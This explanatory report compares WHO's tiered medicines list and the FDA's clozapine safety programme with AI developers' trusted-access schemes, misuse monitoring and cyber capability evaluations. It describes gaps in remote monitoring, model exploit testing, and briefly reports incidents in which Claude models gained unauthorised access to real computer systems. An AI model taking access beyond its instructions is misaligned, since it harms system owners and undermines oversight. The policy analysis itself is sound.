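Getting a cancer medicine from WHO's list to a patient takes many steps. Only 8% of countries have aligned their national lists with WHO's recommendations on cancer medicines, according to NCD Alliance's *What the revision of the WHO Essential Medicines List means for NCDs*. The alliance, which campaigns on noncommunicable diseases, adds that many poorer countries then face high prices, too little diagnostic capacity and weak supply chains. A country could fix any one of these problems and still treat few patients.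 The 8% figure measures agreement between documents, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have the drugs.

Core status does not guarantee access either. The three-drug combination for cystic fibrosis that WHO made a core medicine in 2025 reaches only about 28% of patients worldwide, by the alliance's account, and its American list price is as high as $322,000 a year. The declaration that governments prepared for the United Nations' 2025 meeting on noncommunicable diseases set a target that, by 2030, at least 80% of primary care facilities should have affordable access to the medicines and technologies WHO recommends for those diseases and for mental health. Because the target includes technologies, a ministry could not meet it with medicines alone.

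### Clozapine and the risk to white blood cells

Clozapine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of such patients improved on clozapine, compared with 4% on the older drug chlorpromazine. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. In a two-year comparison with olanzapine, another antipsychotic, 24% of patients on clozapine attempted suicide or went into hospital to prevent an attempt, compared with 32% on olanzapine.

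Clozapine's best-known danger is severe neutropenia, formerly called agranulocytosis, a collapse in neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. Patients can die of infections that a healthy person would survive. The danger became clear in Finland in the 1970s. *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* reports 18 cases and eight deaths among 2,000 patients, though other accounts give slightly lower counts. Several countries withdrew the drug, and it did not reach the American market until 1989.

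Regular blood counts can catch the fall in neutrophils early enough for a doctor to stop the drug and treat the patient. *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, a set of FDA presentations (Farchione, 2024), reports that among patients who developed severe neutropenia, between 35% and 44% of those who were not monitored died, compared with 6% or less of those who were. The evidence on unmonitored patients is thin and comes mainly from the Finnish cases. Treatment of the condition has also improved since then, so blood counts may not explain the whole difference.

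Among 6,488 patients in the American veterans' health system, about 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year of starting treatment, and it was most frequent in the first three months. But about a fifth of cases occurred after more than two years of treatment, so a doctor can't say at any point that the risk has passed.

### What the American programme required

The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that its manufacturer restrict distribution. Patients needed a blood count every week, and pharmacies could supply only enough tablets to last until the next one. Pharmacies also had to check a national file of people who had developed severe neutropenia on the drug and must not take it again. As other companies began to sell clozapine, each set up its own registry, and by 2015 there were six.

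That year the FDA replaced them with a single risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS. This is a safety programme that the agency can require for a medicine with serious risks, in addition to the usual warnings on the label. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) notes that only a few medicines have one. On paper, the clozapine programme worked as follows:

- The prescriber read the safety material, passed a knowledge test and enrolled. For each patient, the prescriber then explained the risk, completed an enrolment form and reported the blood counts.
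- The patient had a blood count before starting, then every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every four weeks after that.
- The pharmacy also had to enrol, and a representative had to pass the test. Before each supply, it asked the programme for authorisation. The programme confirmed that the prescriber and patient were enrolled and that the latest count was acceptable and no more than seven days old.

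If a patient's count was low, the prescriber could still authorise more clozapine after judging that the benefit to that patient outweighed the risk. The prescriber had to record this decision before the pharmacy could dispense the drug.

About 50,000 prescribers and 28,000 pharmacies needed to certify. The companies running the programme had technical problems almost immediately, and within weeks of approving it the FDA told pharmacies they could dispense without the checks. The agency later introduced some requirements, then suspended them after a relaunch in November 2021 forced everyone to enrol again, which led to long phone waits and interrupted treatment.

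| Requirement | May 2016 | February 2019 | November 2021 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient enrolled | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| An acceptable blood count on file, or the prescriber's reason for treating without one | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Prescriber certified | Not enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Pharmacy certified | Not enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
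| Up-to-date blood count on file | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |

The FDA never enforced the most important requirement, a recent blood count. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that enforcing it would leave 52% of clozapine patients without their medicine. The estimate was based on records, so many of those patients may have had a count that nobody had entered in the system, but a pharmacist using the programme could not tell whether they had.

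In a correction, FDA (2024) reported that the exemptions had given 64,208 patients access to clozapine when some of the programme's conditions were not met. The agency withdrew its staff's earlier estimate that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 people a year.

### Testing and under-use

Blood testing under the programme was patchy. In insurance records from 2020 and 2021, about 22% of new courses of clozapine had no recorded neutrophil count in the first six months, when the risk is greatest. The figure had been about 16% in the years before the single programme began. The pandemic may explain part of the increase, since the FDA let prescribers forgo tests for compelling reasons during it. Between 7% and 12% of courses had no gap longer than ten days between tests, depending on how the researchers defined a new course.

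The veterans' health system did much better. About 70% of its patients had at least 21 tests in the first six months, when weekly testing would give 26. The same national rules applied to all patients, so the difference probably has more to do with the veterans' system having clinics, pharmacies and laboratories under one organisation. More complete records may also explain some of it. Either way, the legal requirement did not produce regular testing where it was hard to arrange.

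Most of the people who might have benefited from clozapine were not taking it. American pharmacies dispensed it to 148,000 outpatients in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million people had treatment-resistant schizophrenia. Even if all those outpatients had the resistant form, the drug was reaching only 12% to 18% of people with the condition. Use among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older and disabled people, fell by 18% from 2015 to 2020, according to *Declines and pronounced state-level variation in clozapine use among Medicare patients*.

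It is uncertain how much of this the programme caused. Of 196 doctors who answered a survey for the FDA, 71% thought the safety requirements were burdensome for most patients, and 60% agreed that the requirements had often delayed treatment. But 77% considered the blood tests clinically necessary, and 66% thought it reasonable to certify prescribers. Only about a quarter of the doctors approached replied, and those who disliked the programme may have been more likely to reply.

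Under-use of clozapine is also common in countries that never had the American rules. *Global trends in clozapine utilisation between 2014 and 2024* cites earlier research that found more than 300-fold differences in use between countries. *Adult psychiatrists' views on clozapine prescribing for schizophrenia in Germany* attributes under-use mainly to prescribers, who often don't offer the drug because they expect patients to refuse the monitoring and side effects. Yet most patients who take it prefer it to their previous treatment. For an American psychiatrist with the same expectations, the programme's forms would have been another reason to choose a different treatment.

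### Why the FDA ended the programme

The FDA put the question to two of its advisory committees in November 2024. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records a vote of 14 to 1 that safe use did not require prescribers to document blood counts and pharmacies to verify them, and another vote of 14 to 1 against compulsory education. Most members thought that psychiatrists already knew about neutropenia and would keep testing. They pointed out that doctors monitor patients on other dangerous medicines, including cancer drugs, without such a system. Some members expected a few patients to miss tests without the requirement, but accepted this because more people would be treated.

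Psychiatric News' *FDA Panel Votes 14-1 Against Clozapine* (2024) reported that one panellist, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach". A compulsory check on one risk can also make other risks seem less important. Several panellists worried that the attention to neutropenia had led prescribers to neglect clozapine's other dangers, such as severe constipation and inflammation of the heart muscle.

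The companies that sell clozapine viewed the programme more favourably. In their group's presentation to the committees (CPMG, 2024), they argued that enrolment matched or exceeded earlier levels and that the programme helped participants document their monitoring. The FDA's own review also found high rates of testing among participants. But participation was by then in effect voluntary, and doctors who complete optional paperwork are probably also careful about blood tests.

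On 24 February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, which it formally removed on 13 June. FDA (2025) explained that the risk of neutropenia remained but that the label, with its prominent warning and a new guide for patients, was enough to manage it. It added that prescribers knew more about the danger than in 1989 and that removing the programme should make clozapine easier to get. The agency still recommends the same schedule of blood counts, but pharmacists no longer have to see the results before they dispense the drug.

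The FDA acknowledged a gap in the evidence for this decision. It had never fully enforced the programme, so nobody could determine how much the programme had reduced the harm from neutropenia. A stricter version might have saved lives, but the manufacturers estimated that it would first have cut off about half the patients from the drug. Perhaps American psychiatrists test reliably today because the rules required them to for 35 years. If so, testing could decline as doctors who never worked under those rules enter practice, and a study done soon after the change would miss the decline.

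The first results show a modest rise in clozapine prescribing. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, examined the records of 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. New prescriptions rose gradually, from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 person-months before the FDA changed its policy to 15.0 afterward. The share of patients with a clozapine prescription rose from about 6% to 7%.

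The rate of new clozapine patients rose because the number of people in the records who could have started the drug fell faster than the average count of new patients, which dropped slightly from 154 to 140 a month. The study had no comparison group, and Preusch and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the end of the programme caused the increase. They measured prescriptions, so the study doesn't show whether more patients have gone without blood tests or died of infections. It does suggest that the programme was only one of several obstacles to treatment.

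### Advising and gating

WHO's complementary list and the FDA's clozapine programme both started from the fact that clozapine is dangerous without a laboratory to count white cells. WHO uses this fact to advise health ministries. The FDA did not let a patient have the medicine until somebody supplied evidence that this monitoring was in place.

Advice and a gate differ most when something goes wrong. If a patient's blood sample is lost on the way to the laboratory, a doctor working from advice can consider how long the patient has been on clozapine, what the earlier counts were and how ill the patient would become without it. However, advice also lets a careless doctor give the drug without testing. Under a gate, the pharmacist has to refuse unless the rules include an exemption and someone has time to complete it, so a patient who has done everything right may go home without the drug. Stopping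 clozapine also carries a risk, because the people who take it have already failed to improve on other medicines.

A gate is also harder to build than a list. The FDA considered dropping every requirement except prescriber training, but its staff concluded that pharmacies would still have to be certified, because a training rule has no effect unless whoever dispenses the drug can check that the prescriber was trained. Each condition needs someone to report that it has been met, a database to hold the report and a pharmacist to check it, and a failure at any step can interrupt treatment. WHO's list needs none of this, which helps explain how countries with very different health systems can use it.

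AI developers' access programmes withhold restricted capabilities from users who don't have approval. In this respect they resemble the clozapine programme much more than WHO's list. Comparing them with the complementary list can mislead anyone who assumes that it also restricts access to the medicines on it.

Some designs fall between plain advice and a permanent mandatory check. Kenya limits methadone to one type of clinic but lets the staff there decide how to treat each patient. European regulators allow yearly blood counts after a patient has taken clozapine for two years without neutropenia. The one adviser who voted to keep the FDA's blood-count check wanted it mainly for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, with a simpler system and an exemption for patients who could not otherwise get the drug.

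## What AI developers require before they unlock a capability

The clozapine programme relied on tens of thousands of prescribers and pharmacies to report to a central database and check it. An AI developer that controls its model's weights can do much of this work itself, because users' requests pass through computers that it or a cloud partner runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this through trusted access programmes, in which they vet applicants, loosen some safeguards for approved accounts and monitor how those accounts are used.

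Most of the conditions that AI developers set for unlocking a capability establish who the user is or keep other people out of the account. Few test whether the user can do the work well. This makes them less like WHO's requirement for specialist staff and facilities, which puts a medicine on the complementary list, than they first appear.

### Anthropic's three tiers for security work

To test their defenses, companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and red teams to imitate real attackers. This work sometimes involves writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Claude's ordinary safeguards may block requests for help with this work, so Anthropic lets security professionals apply for looser safeguards.

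Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated on 6 October 2026, describes a scheme with three tiers of access, each covering Claude Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models. The scheme previously had a single tier and did not cover Mythos. Customers need no approval for everyday tasks such as reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
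|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
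| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor sign-in, new access keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant sign-in, new access keys at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same as for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

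An access key is a code that a customer's software uses to connect to the model. Replacing keys often means that a stolen one soon stops working. Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a method that a fake login page cannot capture. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access too, and will stop accepting long-lived keys there.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Every applicant, even one that runs a power grid, has to show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

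Anthropic checks identity in every tier but never requires a professional certificate. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an owner or administrator of its account must submit the application. For Defense Access, the applicant then describes its security work, confirms that it has the required security controls and accepts the terms.

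For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of skill and good standing, which varies with the applicant:

- An in-house red team documents its employer's security programme, for example with an audit certificate or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide staff certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
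- A government red team provides the same evidence about its members and its authority, but does not have to document a wider security programme.
- An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVE.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

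Anthropic looks for evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. It is less strict about security controls, which applicants "attest" to, or formally declare. Software enforces a few of the rules afterwards. On Anthropic's own console, a group of users has no access until its key settings comply, and an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access for everyone until it is back within the limit. But software cannot verify that an employer did its background checks or that a system's owner agreed to a test.

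Some activities remain off limits in all three tiers, including mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also stay on, because approval loosens only the cyber safeguards.

Approval normally covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a separate approval for each service. The firm's staff must review the finished work before clients receive it, and clients may not prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products that customers use without directing the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it freely. These rules address a problem also found in drug control, where a lawful buyer passes a drug to someone the seller never approved.

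### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI offers its security products, grouped under the name Daybreak, at three levels of access. Standard access keeps the normal safeguards, which allow threat modelling, code review and patching. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and confirming that a patch works. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. OpenAI says that adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. The models that each level unlocks change as OpenAI releases new ones.

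Red approval makes an organisation eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security work. For its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI must approve the organisation separately and verify its security set-up. The customer's software must also connect from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen access key alone would not give a thief access.

Claude Mythos is Fable with looser safeguards, but OpenAI has also changed a model itself. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than the general model. Approved users at both companies therefore got a model that was more willing to help but only slightly more capable. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, even for vetted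 defenders.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects, and users then turn them on for individual requests. The same engineer can therefore work under ordinary safeguards in the morning and Blue ones in the afternoon.

Before granting access, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so customers cannot simply buy it. The last factor favours applicants whose work protects many others, such as a company that maintains widely used software. Assessing it takes much more judgement than checking a certificate. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders, and directs firms that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme.

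Google takes part in Anthropic's scheme because it sells access to Claude through its cloud. Approved customers on Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location before they can use their approval. Any rules Google applies to its own Gemini models are separate.

### Access for biologists

Biologists waited longer than security teams for their own programme. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced free and discounted subscriptions for 10,000 researchers. Fable was still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use the less capable Opus models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a scheme it was developing with the US government.

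That scheme is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says participants use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, while all other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic says researchers can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the programme. The company's announcements explain the programme's purpose but include no list of required staff, certificates or laboratory controls like the one for red teams.

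OpenAI's biology programmes come closer to WHO's idea of supporting infrastructure. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Biosafety controls are the practices and equipment that stop organisms from infecting laboratory workers or escaping. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons.

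OpenAI says it considers a research institute's biosafety and security controls, but it gives no minimum standard for either. The biosafety controls are the closest match to the complementary list in any of the programmes because, like a hospital's laboratory, they make risky work safer. The match is partial because good containment reduces the danger of a laboratory accident but doesn't stop a researcher who intends harm from copying an answer from the screen and taking it home. Security controls matter more against that danger.

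A second scheme gives vetted organisations wider use of OpenAI's general models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose consistent with its mission. The organisation may use the access only for the kinds of work described in its approved application, such as vaccine development, diagnostics or public health.

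The contract for this scheme deals at length with insider risk, the danger that an authorised employee will misuse access. It covers channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who oversees use of the scheme. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must also report any important change to the information in its application.

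Kenya's levels of care lack this duty to report changes, and a hospital keeps its level even after its only anaesthetist leaves. A research institute whose security lead resigns must tell OpenAI or be in breach of contract. OpenAI may not otherwise hear of the resignation, so it still relies heavily on the institute's honesty. Under the contract, most customers must also pay for third-party claims if anyone uses their access in violation of the terms. This gives them a good reason to keep accounts secure, but it may also make them reluctant to admit a breach.

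OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for a third group. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that its first customers at launch in April included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI wanted organisations that did legitimate research, worked to improve human health and had strong security and governance. Laboratories at American universities can apply by a separate academic route, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

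### Five kinds of requirement

The conditions in these programmes fall into five groups, and a complementary medicine has a close counterpart for only some of them.

| Kind | What developers ask for | Nearest counterpart for a medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID, business registration, authority to apply | A prescriber's licence, which national law governs |
| Account security | Phishing-resistant sign-in, controlled devices, limits on users, insider-risk controls | Records and legal custody of narcotics, under drug control law |
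| Authorisation | The system owner's permission for each test, approved research uses | A permitted use, such as methadone within a support programme |
| Expertise | Certificates, published work, test reports | Specialist care and training |
| Monitoring | Stored requests, automated review, reports of incidents | Blood tests and other monitoring of the patient |

Expertise is the clearest overlap between WHO's definition of the complementary list and the developers' requirements, though the developers ask for less of it than one might expect. WHO's definition does not mention identity checks or secure accounts. Applicants for Defense Access describe their work instead of taking a skills test. Under Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user in the organisation, including any who never do security work.

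Red Team Access has a higher standard, but the evidence it requires covers the team as a whole. A small firm needs two certified testers and can then add uncertified colleagues from the team named in its application, if they meet the security rules. A specialist medicine, by contrast, usually needs a specialist to treat or supervise each patient. The clozapine programme at least tested each prescriber's knowledge, and none of the AI programmes describes an equivalent test.

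Anthropic grants Defense Access based on verified identity or affiliation rather than expertise. A new employee at a verified company can have it on the first day of work, with no certificate and little experience, but a highly skilled independent researcher who refuses to show a passport cannot get it. A hospital choosing between two surgeons would instead consider their qualifications and experience.

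AI developers have reasons to check skill lightly in cybersecurity. An unskilled defender who misreads the model's findings may waste time or break a system, but the system usually belongs to the defender's employer, who can supervise. Requiring certificates would also exclude self-taught people, who find many flaws through bug bounties. The case for light checks is weaker for red teams, because a clumsy test of a live system can interrupt a service that other people use.

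Authorisation is hard to fit into either of WHO's tiers because it applies to a particular occasion. A tester may have permission to attack a bank's website this week but not next month. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that their general procedure is to obtain permission before each test, but applicants do not send Anthropic the permission for every job.

### Monitoring at a distance

A clinic that prescribes clozapine needs a laboratory nearby for blood tests, but a company that uses a restricted model needs no local equivalent because the developer can monitor the model's use from its own offices. A two-person security firm can therefore have the same automated monitoring as a large bank, at a lower cost than any health ministry would pay to supply a remote hospital with blood tests.

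To catch some of the worst misuse, the developer has to keep records of requests. Anthropic points out that espionage or data extortion may become visible only when classifiers can compare many requests. Beginning with Fable 5, it has stored prompts and responses for 30 days by default, and it applies the same rule to Mythos. Its employees cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at some of them, for example after an automated flag.

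Storage caused difficulties for banks, hospitals, law firms and others with strict duties of confidentiality. Many had bought AI services under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer analyses requests and then discards them. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes as follows:

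1. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and can protect them with its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If the systems detect something, they send a flag to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

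Customers can choose these options separately. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfers. The system was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In the meantime, eligible Cyber Verification Program customers who already had zero data retention could keep that arrangement.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards move part of the infrastructure back to the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm that chooses this arrangement must staff the alert queue. It needs people who can recognise a false alarm and act quickly on a real one, much as a clozapine clinic needs somebody to read the blood count. Anthropic's published conditions for the Cyber Verification Program set no minimum number of such reviewers and no deadline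 for handling an alert.

The customer's staff are well placed to deal with someone using a stolen password, or with a dishonest colleague, because they know who should have been working at the time and on what. If the organisation's leaders are behind the misuse, however, the alert goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse under the new system, but its announcements do not explain what it would do if a customer ignored a flag.

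OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also leaves the records with the customer, or stores them under keys the customer controls. But OpenAI receives a narrow safety signal, without the prompts and responses behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would therefore learn of a possible problem even if the customer wanted to hide it, but would have less information for deciding whether the alarm was false. The company was testing the system with early customers in August, and it now expects users of GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to have set it up.

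The monitoring rules have also kept out some customers because of the cloud service they use, regardless of their skill or honesty. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not support such review. For now, only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. A security team with the right staff and certificates may therefore have to wait.

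Remote monitoring is also limited because the developer sees requests and answers but often cannot see what happens next. Clozapine's prescribers can use a blood count to check directly for the fall in white blood cells they fear, but a record of someone asking for an exploit does not show whether they used it on a test machine or on a stranger's network. The developer has to infer that from the pattern of requests, so it wants weeks of them.

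### False blocks, delays and stolen accounts

Anthropic's broad filters for Fable drew a backlash from AI researchers at the June launch, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. By August the company had made the biology filters more precise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests, so Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer most of the questions that the June filters had diverted. Users saw the largest change in everyday health and educational questions, such as those about symptoms or test results. Professional researchers gained much less, because the company still sent questions about life sciences research and development to Opus.

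In cybersecurity, Anthropic expected an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session among programmers using Fable 5.1. Part of that drop came from the company's decision to let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, so it does not reflect accuracy alone. The figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements and describes the public model, so it does not show how often approved users are still wrongly blocked. Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program to expect some wrongful blocks, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even to customers with Red access.

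Delays also harm legitimate users. High demand in the autumn pushed reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Anthropic reduces the harm by giving applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest of their request. A company in the middle of a cyberattack would mostly need Defense Access, which covers incident response and has a two-day review target. Two days is still a long time during an attack, so a sensible security team would apply in advance.

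There is less evidence about misuse of the restricted versions. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models in general, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, sometimes with credentials stolen from business customers. It gives no count and doesn't specify whether any of the stolen accounts had looser safeguards, so the report can't be used to calculate how often vetted access leaks. It does support the emphasis on account security, since an identity check at application doesn't protect against someone who later steals the approved person's login.

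Vetting also cannot prevent harm that no user intended. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A trustworthy customer with a secure account could still have an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, though monitoring may catch this.

### More flaws than partners can fix

The best evidence on what users need to benefit from a restricted capability comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. It began in early April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used the model to search their software for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the beginning of June.

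That is an average of more than 200 per partner in about two months, although the number probably varied between partners. After the model finds a flaw, someone has to verify that it is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write and test a repair, and get users to install the new version. A partner that could complete these steps for one flaw every working day would need about 40 weeks to handle 200. Anthropic concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck in cybersecurity.

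The June announcement gives no figure for how many of the flaws the partners had repaired, so the 10,000 figure doesn't show how much security improved. In the short term, a large backlog may add to the danger, because an intruder who stole the list of serious unrepaired flaws could exploit them. But the flaws existed before the model found them, and a defender who knows of a weakness can often limit the damage before a full repair is ready.

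Anthropic responded by extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. It also began to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them. Partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before release. Anthropic was also discussing with others how to review and patch more open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

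A model that finds more software flaws than an organisation can fix is like a screening programme that finds more disease than local hospitals can treat. WHO's approach to complementary medicines would lead a health ministry to ask about the hospitals as well as the test. An AI developer can similarly ask whether an organisation has enough engineers to deal with what the model finds. Anthropic's rules for the Cyber Verification Program address this only indirectly. An in-house red team can document its employer's security programme in several ways, including by showing that the company has a long-running paid bug bounty, which is some evidence that it can handle reports of flaws.

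In many cases, it would be a mistake to require users to show that they can fix flaws before giving them access. The volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software may have the least time to fix flaws, and excluding them would leave those flaws for someone else to find. Anthropic expected other companies to have similarly capable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It would be more useful to treat missing repair capacity as WHO treats a missing laboratory, which a health system has to supply if the medicine is to do any good.

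## How an AI capability could be assigned to a tier

WHO's committee decides whether a medicine belongs on the core or complementary list by reading trials of what it does for patients and considering what staff need to give it safely. For an AI capability, the nearest substitute for a clinical trial is a capability evaluation, which tests how well a model performs a task, including a dangerous one. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Anyone drawing up a tiered list would also have to use the results to work out what infrastructure a user must have.

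### Tests and thresholds

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical capability, it must also apply safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

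Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar system. It defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Since a model can improve between full assessments, Google also sets alert thresholds to warn that the model may soon reach such a level. Google reassesses a later version if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

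OpenAI applied its cybersecurity threshold to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

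OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had concluded by 1 September that the model was Critical. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted.

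OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for caution, whereas in 2003 WHO's reviewers put medicines on the core list when in doubt, unless cost counted against them. Both choices make sense given the harm a mistake could do. Patients who depend on a basic clinic may go without a medicine that WHO wrongly makes complementary, while an attack capability that OpenAI wrongly leaves open to everyone may cause strangers damage that the company cannot undo. A list of AI capabilities would probably need WHO's rule for tasks that can do only limited harm and OpenAI's for tasks that could do severe harm.

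The Critical rating was based on several kinds of evidence, including ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

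OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained higher privileges in the operating system within 12 hours.

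Irregular, an outside security firm, reached a more cautious conclusion. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Both results can be right, because the targets differed and OpenAI had let Astra direct up to 64 helper agents. A verdict about "well-protected systems" therefore depends on which systems the testers choose and how much effort they allow.

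### What a score can establish

A committee could rely more on a model's success in a test than on its failure, because better prompts, extra training or more time might bring out abilities that the testers missed. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do for this reason.

Even when a model succeeds at a test, evaluators have to interpret the result. To decide whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill and compared the scores with thresholds based on how human experts had performed. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated what Astra's score would have been if every refusal counted as correct.

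| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
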